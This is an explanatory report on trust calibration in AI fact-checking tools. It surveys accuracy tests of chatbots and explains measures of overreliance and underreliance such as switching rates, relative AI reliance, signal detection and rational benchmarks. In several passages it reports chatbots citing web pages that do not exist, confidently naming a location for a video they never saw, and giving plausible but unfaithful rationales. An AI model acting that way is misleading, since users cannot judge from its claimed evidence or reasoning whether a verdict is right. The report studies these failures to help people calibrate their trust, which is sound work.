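# Trust calibration in AI fact-checking: how transparency features change what users believe and accept

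## What trust calibration means and what AI fact-checking tools show their users

An AI fact-checking tool takes a claim, a headline or a social media post and returns a verdict of true, false or somewhere in between. Most tools also show transparency features, such as a written reason for the verdict, a confidence figure or links to sources. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust or follow a tool and how often its verdicts are right. A user with well-calibrated trust accepts right verdicts and rejects wrong ones. Accepting a wrong verdict is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

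Designers add transparency features hoping to reduce both underreliance, where users reject correct verdicts, and overreliance, where they accept wrong ones. But a feature that makes a tool more convincing can reduce underreliance while increasing overreliance, because users accept more verdicts whether they are right or wrong. Studies of any feature therefore need to test whether it helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones or only makes them agree more often.

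### From claim to verdict

In June 2026, Russian shelling hit the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, used this false claim in a test question that asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. It was one of 30 questions they put to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. All the chatbots' answers pointed out that the premise was false, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

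An answer like that usually takes four stages, beginning with finding the claim. Here the claim is implied by the user's question, which assumes that Ukraine did the bombing. A tool that answers the question as worded leaves that false claim unchecked. The user sees no part of this stage except their own question. Newsroom software, by contrast, scans speeches or posts at this stage and gives the fact-checker a list of statements that may need checking.

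The next step is retrieval. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works in the usual order. One component writes several search queries about the claim and the story around it, then fetches the top-ranked documents for each. A chatbot user may see a notice that a search is running, and later some links, but normally doesn't see the documents that the tool fetched and then ignored.

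A language model then reads the documents and chooses a verdict. Sahnan and colleagues' system needs a set of labels to choose from, because fact-checking organisations use different ones. Snopes has "mixture" and "mostly false", while USA Today has "missing context". Chatbots tend to put the verdict into a sentence instead. Gemini, for example, replied that the claim about the monastery "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign".

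The last stage is the rationale, the written explanation of why the tool reached its verdict. In Gemini's sentence, the rationale was that the campaign aimed to deflect blame after a major strike. Some models also display a thinking trace, the text they generate before the final answer.

Mistakes can occur at any of these stages, and the finished answer may not show where. Sahnan and colleagues give an example in which a model labelled a claim about a gun ban true after making two mistakes. It based its argument on an inauthentic source, which is a retrieval problem, and it treated a finding about an assault weapons ban as if it applied to a complete gun ban, which is a reasoning problem. Professional fact-checkers had used the same source only as an example of where the claim was spreading.

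Most people who encounter AI fact-checking in 2026 do so through a general chatbot or the AI summary above many search results, rather than a dedicated fact-checking product. On X, users can call up the chatbot Grok in the replies under a post. Journalists have their own software, though Sahnan and colleagues note that fact-checkers remain sceptical of tools designed to automate the whole job and prefer ones that keep a person involved. The public audience was still fairly small in 2025. According to DW, 7% of online news users got news from AI assistants that year, as did 15% of those under 25.

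### How often the verdicts are right

Judging whether users trust these tools too much requires knowing how reliable the tools are, and the published figures are easy to misread. HealthDay (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had earned a "D" for judging scientific and medical claims. The story was based on a test of business research, described in *Unstable Intelligence*. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true. GPT-3.5 got 76.5% right in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini got 80% right in mid-2025. The "D" reflects a correction for guessing: 80% is 60% of the way from the 50% expected from guessing to a perfect score.

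Even that correction is too kind. On hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time. For overall accuracy to reach 80% despite this, at least three-quarters of the hypotheses must have been supported ones. A program that printed "true" every time would therefore have scored about 76% or better without checking anything. (Cicek and colleagues add that an unsupported hypothesis is not necessarily false, so some of the errors may not be errors.)

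GPT-5 mini was right on all ten tries for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong on all ten for 13.9%. For the other 13% or so, its answer changed between tries. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times. This would expose the inconsistent answers but not the larger problem of consistently wrong ones.

NPR's test is skewed the other way, since every item was a false narrative spread by China, Iran or Russia. A tool that called everything false would have received a perfect score. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. AI summaries in search engines did worse, and those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the narratives most of the time. Google and DuckDuckGo objected to the method, and Google called the queries rare and unrepresentative.

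NewsGuard had run its own test in August 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases, with rates from 10% for Claude to almost 57% for Inflection's model. The two tests covered different tools and questions, so their results do not show a trend. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* also reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 but never did a year later. This change matters for calibration because a refusal, though frustrating, tells the user that the tool has nothing dependable to offer.

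Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them (EBU, 2025). This headline figure covers more than wrong verdicts. The toolkit that EBU and BBC published alongside the study defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, which includes missing or misleading attribution. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, which are closer to what a fact-checking user would care about, affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

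Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises the largest test covered here that uses actual fact-checks of political claims. Researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked, and asked each model to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen. This is harder than choosing between true and false, because a near miss still counts as wrong. Curated evidence helped the models, which suggests that much of their difficulty is in finding the right evidence.

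Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found something similar in newer models. From February 2026 it put claims to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.1 Pro, just before publishing its own checks of the same claims. It counted 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many answers it had collected, so there is no error rate to compare with the others. Many errors concerned breaking news and images. Once Full Fact's article was online, several of the models gave corrected answers and often cited it, so their reliability depended partly on human fact-checkers having already checked the claim.

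The companies disputed the trial. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI said that Full Fact had tested through a developer interface and had sent links to posts instead of the images and videos themselves. OpenAI's criticism of the test is fair, but it raises a concern about the tool. ChatGPT had matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to a named street in Tel Aviv, and it should not have named a street if it never received the video.

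The tools do well on some claims and badly on others, so their scores depend heavily on which claims the testers picked. These results can't be combined into one score that users could apply to every claim.

### Trust that fits the tool

Engineers faced the problem of trust calibration with autopilots long before chatbots existed. The standard account is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that opens with failures caused by too much trust and too little. Pilots let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Meanwhile, some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers that would have helped them.

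Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not fully determine. A reader may trust a fact-checking tool but not open it because that takes too long, or may doubt the tool but follow its verdict because a deadline is close. An experiment that only asks people whether they trust a tool can therefore miss what they do with its verdicts.

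Lee and See describe several ways trust can be poorly matched to a tool. The simplest is poor calibration, where a person trusts the tool too much or too little. Suppose a tool is right three times in four. Someone who treats its verdicts as settled fact overtrusts it, while someone who ignores it after seeing it fail once shows what they call distrust.

Resolution is how much a user's trust changes when a tool's reliability changes. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on old, well-documented claims and 55% of the time on breaking news, and a user feels 80% sure of it on the old claims and 70% sure on the news. The user's average trust is about right, but it differs by only 10 points between the two kinds of claim, while reliability differs by 40. As a result, the user is bad at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and will double-check verdicts on old claims that hardly need it and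 accept verdicts on news that are little better than a coin flip.

Specificity concerns what a person's trust attaches to. When functional specificity is low, someone trusts or distrusts the tool as a whole and ignores differences between its functions. A user who has seen a chatbot handle crime statistics correctly may then trust it to check a photograph. In Full Fact's trial, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, an error that a user could not have predicted from the chatbots' skill with statistics.

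Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the questions were reliable. But when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the results. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over. A user who trusts a chatbot because it answered well last month has no reason to expect these errors.

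A well-known psychological cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite having contrary information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, reporting on research by the Open Data Institute, attributes this to people overlooking signs of an error or taking the system's judgement to be better than their own. For example, a Glaswegian might recognise the street in the video of the fire, read that it is Tel Aviv, and decide that they must have been mistaken. Many users of fact-checking tools are in a weaker position because they ask about things they don't know and have no contrary information to consider.

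### What the tools show, and what it is for

Lee and See also divide the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it, process is how it works, and purpose is why it was built and whether it is doing its intended job. The transparency features of fact-checking tools fit this scheme fairly well.

| Feature | What the user sees | The hope behind it |
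|---|---|---|
| Model confidence (performance) | The tool's own estimate of the chance that its verdict is right | Users lean on confident verdicts and check the doubtful ones |
| Rationale (process) | A written explanation of the verdict | Users notice when the reasoning is bad |
| Highlights (process) | Marked words or passages said to have influenced the verdict | Users see whether the tool reacted to something relevant |
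| Evidence (process) | Documents or passages on which the verdict is said to rest | Users check the verdict against the sources |
| Identity of the checker (purpose) | A notice that an AI, a journalist or an organisation made the judgement | Users apply what they know about that kind of checker |

A transparency feature can help users calibrate their trust only if it gives them real information about whether the verdict is right. A confidence score, for example, helps only if the tool is right more often when the score is high. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, complained that the chatbots in the charity's study used the same confident tone for correct answers, outdated ones and accounts of things that had not happened yet. A uniform tone like that doesn't help users judge which answers are right.

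The difficulty is harder to see with rationales. A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the tool reached its verdict, and plausible if it convinces the reader. It can have either property without the other. A model might rate a claim false because the wording resembles hoaxes in its training data, then write a paragraph about official statistics. That paragraph could be accurate and persuasive even though the statistics played no part in the verdict. A faithful rationale can also be wrong. The argument about the gun ban was bad, but if it did report how the model reached "true", a careful reader could have spotted the dubious source and rejected the verdict, whereas a merely plausible rationale would have hidden that weakness.

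Evidence can be unfaithful in the same way. In 2026, the research organisation Just Facts put 100 questions built around false claims to each of four paid chatbots. Between 73% and 94% of the answers were correct, depending on the chatbot and the political slant of the claims. But Just Facts judged only 46% of the 419 cited sources valid, and 104 were web pages that did not exist, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu*. These figures rest on one organisation's own grading, so they deserve some caution. Still, a chatbot cannot have based its verdict on a page that does not exist. Such a citation would falsely reassure users who never click it, and might lead those who do to reject a correct answer.

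ADPolished answers may even be more likely to contain errors. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports Forum AI's statement that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average score for source quality, but more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it holds, people who judge answers by their polish will put the most trust in the least reliable ones.

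A reader can judge whether a rationale is plausible by reading it closely, but testing whether it is faithful requires an intervention, such as removing the document it cites and seeing whether the verdict changes. The system of Sahnan and colleagues allows roughly this kind of test. When a fact-checker objects to a step in the thinking trace, the software deletes or rewrites that step, and the model generates a new verdict from the edited text. If the verdict changes, the trace at least partly influenced it, although other influences may never have appeared in the trace. A reader of an ordinary chatbot answer can ask a follow-up question, but the reply is also generated text and may be just as plausible as the first answer.

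## How trust and reliance are measured

To learn whether a rationale improves users' judgement or only persuades them, researchers can ask people how much they trust a tool or observe what they do with its verdicts. The two methods often produce different results. Results can also vary with how the same behaviour is measured, so one interface may score higher than another on one measure and lower on a different one.

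### Questionnaires

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000 for automation in general, and researchers often replace "system" with "AI" in its wording. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "the system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Someone who gave every trust statement a 5 and every distrust statement a 2 would score about 5.4.

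Other questionnaires come from research on online shopping. In 2002, McKnight and colleagues separated trusting beliefs, which are about the other party's competence, honesty and goodwill, from trusting intentions, which are about one's willingness to depend on that party. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured trust in an AI adviser with four statements of belief, drawn partly from this research. Two of them were "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The the second suits a financial adviser better than a program that sorts text. A statement of intention would be, for instance, "I would share a story that this tool had rated true."

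A higher score on any of these questionnaires does not show better calibration, because the score contains no information about the tool. Suppose a designer adds rationales to a fact-checking tool and average trust rises from 4 to 5 out of 7. The increase is probably good if users had been ignoring a tool that is right 95% of the time, and probably bad if the tool is right only 60% of the time. No one can say what percentage of right verdicts would justify a score of 5, either. Researchers can address this by measuring trust in tools that differ in reliability, or in one tool on kinds of claim where its reliability differs, and checking whether the scores differ too.

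Trust scores are also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how often people followed an AI's advice and their scores on a scale of trust, belief and intention, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Scores tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. These correlations don't show which came first, but if checking sources makes people warier, a feature that encourages checking could improve decisions while lowering trust scores.

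In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was almost the same with highlights (4.40 out of 7) as without (4.45). But people who started with a wrong answer and then received right advice switched to it 39% of the time with highlights and 30% without, an effect that the questionnaire alone would have missed.

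### Agreeing and switching

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement percentage, the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch percentage covers only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, and is the share of those in which they then adopted its answer.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used both measures in an early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 crowdworkers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, from eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant did 40 more, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one. Participants first made a prediction, then saw information from a machine learning model, then chose between their own prediction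 and the model's.

Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures were accurate. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many cases in which the model was close to guessing. Some participants saw the model's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

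Without confidence scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was very high or close to chance. With the scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to decide without seeing the answer. The scores therefore improved resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with reliability.

The participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. On their own they were right 65% of the time, against 75% for the model, and they struggled with the same cases that the model did. When the model's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. When it was low, they had good reason to doubt the model but no better answer of their own. A user is in the same position when a fact-checking tool reports 55% confidence in a verdict on breaking news, unless they know something about the event.

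In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart showing how much each attribute raised or lowered the prediction. People switched about as often as those who saw no extra information, and the charts did not make them more selective. Only nine people saw the charts, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the charts looked equally sensible whether the model was sure or not. Marital status, for example, often appeared as the main reason for predicting a high income.

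In this comparison, people who saw confidence scores switched significantly more often than the others, but their agreement percentage was not significantly higher. Agreement includes cases in which the person and the model gave the same answer from the start, and these dilute any effect of the interface.

### Splitting by right and wrong

Neither measure shows whether the verdicts people accepted were correct. Researchers can address this by calculating acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect verdicts. The acceptance rate for incorrect verdicts then measures overreliance, and the rejection rate for correct ones measures underreliance.

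Schemmer and colleagues object that this still doesn't separate reliance from coincidental agreement. If a user already believed a false claim and the tool called it true, the tool may not have caused the user's final mistake. They therefore ask users for an answer before and after showing the advice, exclude every case in which the first answer matched the advice, and calculate two ratios from the remaining cases.

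**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the user began wrong, the tool was right and the user switched ÷ all cases in which the user began wrong and the tool was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the user began right, the tool was wrong and the user held firm ÷ all cases in which the user began right and the tool was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who scored 1 on both would always side with whichever was right, their own judgment or the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same measures to test how an AI's bias affects each kind of reliance.

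The ratios are easy to misread one at a time. In the hotel review experiment, people without highlights had a relative self-reliance of 72%, meaning that when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But people abandoned a right answer 28% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time, so they kept their first answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

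Adding the two ratios and subtracting 1 gives the difference between how often people switch when they should and how often they switch when they shouldn't. This difference was about 1 percentage point without highlights and 8 points with them. Almost all of the improvement came from relative AI reliance, where the result only just reached statistical significance.

### One set of answers, several scores

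A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A user judges 100 claims as true or false, sees the tool's verdict on each, and can then change their answer. Alone, the user would get 60 right and the tool would get 80. The user tries Interface A, which shows only the verdict, and Interface B, which adds a fluent rationale.

| Before any switching | Claims | With Interface A | With Interface B |
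|---|---|---|---|
| User and tool both right | 48 | Keeps all 48 | Keeps all 48 |
| Only the tool right | 32 | Switches on 16 | Switches on 24 |
| Only the user right | 12 | Holds firm on 9 | Holds firm on 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Stays wrong on 8 | Stays wrong on 8 |

The user ends up with 48 + 16 + 9 = 73 right answers with A and 48 + 24 + 4 = 76 with B. Agreement is the number of claims on which the user and the tool initially gave the same answer, which is 56, plus the number of switches. A produces 16 good switches and 3 bad ones, so agreement is 56 + 16 + 3 = 75. B produces 24 good switches and 8 bad ones, so agreement is 56 + 24 + 8 = 88.

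| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 75% | 88% |
| Switching, out of 44 disagreements | 43% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% |
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 55% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.75 | 0.33 |

A company that tracked agreement or accuracy would choose B. With the rationale, the user switches to the tool's verdict on 8 more claims where the tool is right and 5 more where it is wrong, so accuracy rises because the tool is usually right. But the user has become worse at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and the sum of the two ratios minus 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.08. With either interface, the user scores below the 80 they would get by accepting every verdict without reading it.

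B's advantage also depends on the claims. Suppose the next batch covers a subject the user knows better than the tool, so that the tool alone is right on 12 claims and the user alone is right on 32. If the user switches at the same rates as before, A gives 78 right answers and B gives about 68.

In 2019, Lai and Tan tested several kinds of explanation with an AI that detected fake hotel reviews 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people working alone. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People's accuracy still rose because the AI was so much more accurate than they were.

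*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of data, found that explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

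Studies also define "overreliance" differently, which changes the figure they report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about equal numbers used an older definition and a newer one from Schemmer and colleagues. The older definition counts every wrong AI verdict that the user ends up sharing, including the 8 claims on which both were wrong from the start. This puts Interface A's overreliance at 11 out of 20, or 55%. The newer definition leaves out those 8 claims, which lowers it to 3 out of 12, or 25%.

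### Sensitivity, criterion and discernment

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. Here, saying yes means accepting a verdict. Let H be the share of right verdicts that the user accepts and F the share of wrong verdicts that the user accepts. Then:

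**Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)

**Criterion:** c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is 0 when a user accepts right and wrong verdicts equally often, and grows as the two acceptance rates move apart. The criterion is negative for a user who leans towards accepting verdicts, positive for one who leans towards rejecting them, and 0 for one who leans neither way.

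For Interface A, H is 0.80 and F is 0.55, giving a sensitivity of 0.72 and a criterion of −0.48. For Interface B, H is 0.90 and F is 0.80, so sensitivity falls to 0.44 and the criterion to −1.06. The rationale has made the user both less discriminating and much more willing to accept. If it had only made the user more willing to accept, the criterion would have changed but sensitivity would not.

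Discernment measures what people end up believing. It is the share of true claims they believe minus the share of false claims they believe or, if they rate claims on a scale, the average rating of true claims minus that of false claims. If 50 of the 100 invented claims are true, the user's discernment is 20 percentage points when working alone, 46 with Interface A and 52 with Interface B. A user who accepted every verdict would score 60.

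So B is better for discernment and worse for sensitivity. Both can be true because discernment depends on whether the *claim* is true, and sensitivity on whether the *verdict* is right. A user who always accepts a reliable tool's verdicts will have good discernment and no sensitivity. That may be fine for someone who wants a quick answer about a celebrity rumour, but less so if the person is there to catch the tool's mistakes.

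### The best achievable score

In the invented example, someone who sided with the right party in every disagreement would score 92, losing points only for the 8 shared errors. That standard would be unfair to real users, who may have no way of knowing who is right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing users with an ideally rational person who has the same information.

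Their *rational baseline* is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the tool or always keeping one's own first answer. In the example it is 80. The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of someone who sees each claim, the first answer and the verdict, knows how often the first answer and the tool are each right in similar cases, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. If all disagreements look alike, that is always the tool, which is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. The benchmark is then also 80, so even a perfectly rational user would score no higher than someone who always follows the tool.

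Now suppose the user can see what kind of claim is being checked. Of the 44 disagreements, 30 concern well-documented facts, and the tool is right on 28 of them. The other 14 concern breaking news in the user's home town, and the user is right on 10 of them. The rational policy is for users to follow the tool on the documented facts and their own judgment on the local news, which gives 48 + 28 + 10 = 86. The benchmark is thus 6 points above the baseline, which is the most that the user's knowledge can add.

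Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the tool. The rational level here is 30 out of 44, or 68%. Interface A's user, at 43%, relies too little, and Interface B's user, at 73%, relies slightly too much. But the level alone does not show how much each mistake lowers the user's score. To measure this, they calculate the best possible score for someone who accepts the tool's answer as often as the user does but chooses the occasions well.

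With A, the user accepts the tool's answer in 19 disagreements. If all 19 were about documented facts, the expected score would be about 76.5. The user therefore loses 9.5 points by relying too little (the reliance loss) and another 3.5 by choosing the wrong verdicts to accept (the discrimination loss). With B, accepting the best 32 verdicts would give an expected score of about 85. The user loses only 1 point by relying too much and 9 by choosing the wrong verdicts. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 6 points available to put experiments with different stakes on the same scale.

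The two interfaces need different changes. A's user would gain most from relying on the tool more often. B's user already relies on it about as often as they should, so a general warning to be more sceptical would do little good unless it helped them see which verdicts to doubt.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of older data led to much the same advice. Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's suggested answers. Explanations did not improve performance, and the researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, by contrast, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so much better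 than the participants that even a rational person could hardly have improved on it. That made the experiment a poor place to look for useful human judgement.

The benchmark is difficult to calculate when the cases are texts, because no two are alike. If researchers treat each claim as its own category, the rational person can look up who was right, and the benchmark in the example returns to 92. Grouping similar claims, as with the documented facts and the local news, gives a lower and more realistic figure, but that figure depends on how the claims are grouped. Guo and colleagues treat the two results as upper and lower bounds on the true benchmark.

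### Small numbers and first answers

The more precise measures use fewer of the answers that researchers collect. Relative self-reliance in the example depends on 12 claims out of 100. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 16 reviews and received wrong advice on 8 of them. Since people were right a little over half the time on their own, the typical participant had about four chances to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice, and a single answer could change that person's score by 25 percentage points. Averaging over 100 people per group makes the group's score more reliable, but not the score of any one user.

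Sensitivity has a similar problem. If a user accepts every wrong verdict in a short experiment, F is 100% and its z value is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the figures before they can calculate sensitivity. Discernment uses all the answers and needs no adjustment, but it rises when users blindly follow a good tool. So does accuracy, which Raees and Papangelis found reported in 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

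A larger difficulty is that 20 of those 22 experiments asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice. The experiments did this because switching, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated without a first answer. Few people use a fact-checking tool this way. They see a suspicious post and ask the tool about it, often before they have formed an opinion.

Asking people to judge a claim before they see the tool's verdict could change how they respond to that verdict. Thinking about the claim first may protect them from a wrong verdict, and some researchers ask for a first answer for this reason, as one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques that slow people down. But it may also make people stubborn, since changing an answer means admitting a mistake. Some people would also change their minds on a second look without any tool, so the switch percentage includes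 changes the tool didn't cause.

Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and either showed them an algorithm's recommendation from the start or asked for their own prediction first. They found no clear difference between the two groups in accuracy or in the rates of several kinds of error. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, so similar scores may not mean that the groups used the advice similarly. Whether predicting first changes how people use advice is still an open question in criminal justice, and the answer there may not apply to fact-checking, which is a different task.

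Researchers can instead leave out the first answer and recruit a separate group to judge the same claims without the tool. They can then see how far the tool shifts average belief in true and false claims, and how often people accept right and wrong verdicts, but they cannot tell whether a particular person switched answers.

All these measures also assume that a user either accepts or rejects a verdict. Raees and Papangelis note that most research has used classification tasks with fixed right answers, and that text from generative AI may need different measures. A chatbot might call a claim "misleading", give one good reason and one bad one, and add an accurate correction. A reader who believes the correction and ignores the rest has relied on the tool in a way that none of the formulas measures.

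### Testing the trust questionnaires

Researchers have recently begun to check whether their trust questionnaires work for AI. In a study revised in 2025, Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian and colleagues' questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, of which one performed well and the other badly. People gave the chatbot an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7 when it performed well and 2.00 when it performed badly, so the questionnaire registered the difference.

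Researchers have usually combined the scale's 12 statements into one score, which seemed justified because Jian and colleagues had found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. The new data from Scharowski and colleagues did not support this scoring. The correlation was −0.70, and a statistical model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better than a model with one factor, although the two-factor model still missed one of the three thresholds they used for good fit. They recommend calculating two averages, one from the seven trust statements and one from the five distrust statements.

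Separating trust from distrust makes practical sense for fact-checking tools, because a user may trust a chatbot with statistics but distrust it with photographs, and so score fairly high on both. A single score would put this person near the middle of the scale, along with someone who has never used the chatbot and has no opinion. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that part of the separation may come from the wording, since people may answer negatively worded statements differently, or misread them, whatever the subject.

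*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) instead divides trust into cognitive trust, which concerns judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is based more on feeling. Its 27-item scale has 18 items for cognitive trust and 9 for affective trust. A friendly tone could plausibly raise affective trust without making any verdict more accurate, and a combined score would not show which kind of trust had increased.

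Scharowski and colleagues also gave the questionnaire an easy test. Their bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Telling it apart from a good chatbot takes no special knowledge, unlike judging most of the claims that people bring to a fact-checking tool. Their experiment was not designed to show whether the questionnaire could make a harder distinction, such as between a tool that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time.

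## ChatGPT's verdicts beside political headlines

A fact-checking tool can be right about most false claims without making its users better at telling true from false. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, where they showed Americans political headlines with ChatGPT's opinion of each. Their main measure was discernment, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones.

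### What the participants saw

The 2,159 participants roughly matched the US population on age, gender, race, education and party. About half said whether they believed each of 40 headlines, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing each one online. The researchers asked each group only one of these questions because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

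Each half had four conditions, with 241 to 311 people in each. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group saw ChatGPT's answer beneath every headline, a third could choose whether to open it, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people. DeVerna and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that ChatGPT's answers would help.

Twenty headlines were true and came from mainstream outlets such as CNN, Fox News and the New York Times. The other twenty, such as "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers", were false and came mostly from satirical sites. Half of each set favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans.

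To get the AI checks, the researchers typed "I saw something today that claimed", followed by the headline and "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They asked once per headline in January 2023 on the public ChatGPT website, which then ran a version of GPT-3.5 with no web search. Participants saw each reply as a plain paragraph without a verdict label. The reply about the Founding Fathers began with "It is highly unlikely that this claim is true", followed by an explanation that dead people cannot be sued and advice to check credible sources. Three of the researchers read all the replies and sorted them into "true", "false" and "unsure" for the analysis.

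### How ChatGPT did

By that count, ChatGPT judged 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it judged only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the belief data, counts the unsure answers as wrong and puts overall accuracy at 52%. Leaving them out raises it to 84%.

The dates of the headlines explain a lot of this. All 20 true stories appeared between 16 August and 3 September 2022, and ChatGPT's replies gave 2021 as the end of its knowledge, so it could not have had information about any of them. It could still reject most of the false headlines simply because they were absurd. The 90% success rate on false headlines therefore doesn't show how the model would have handled a plausible false story.

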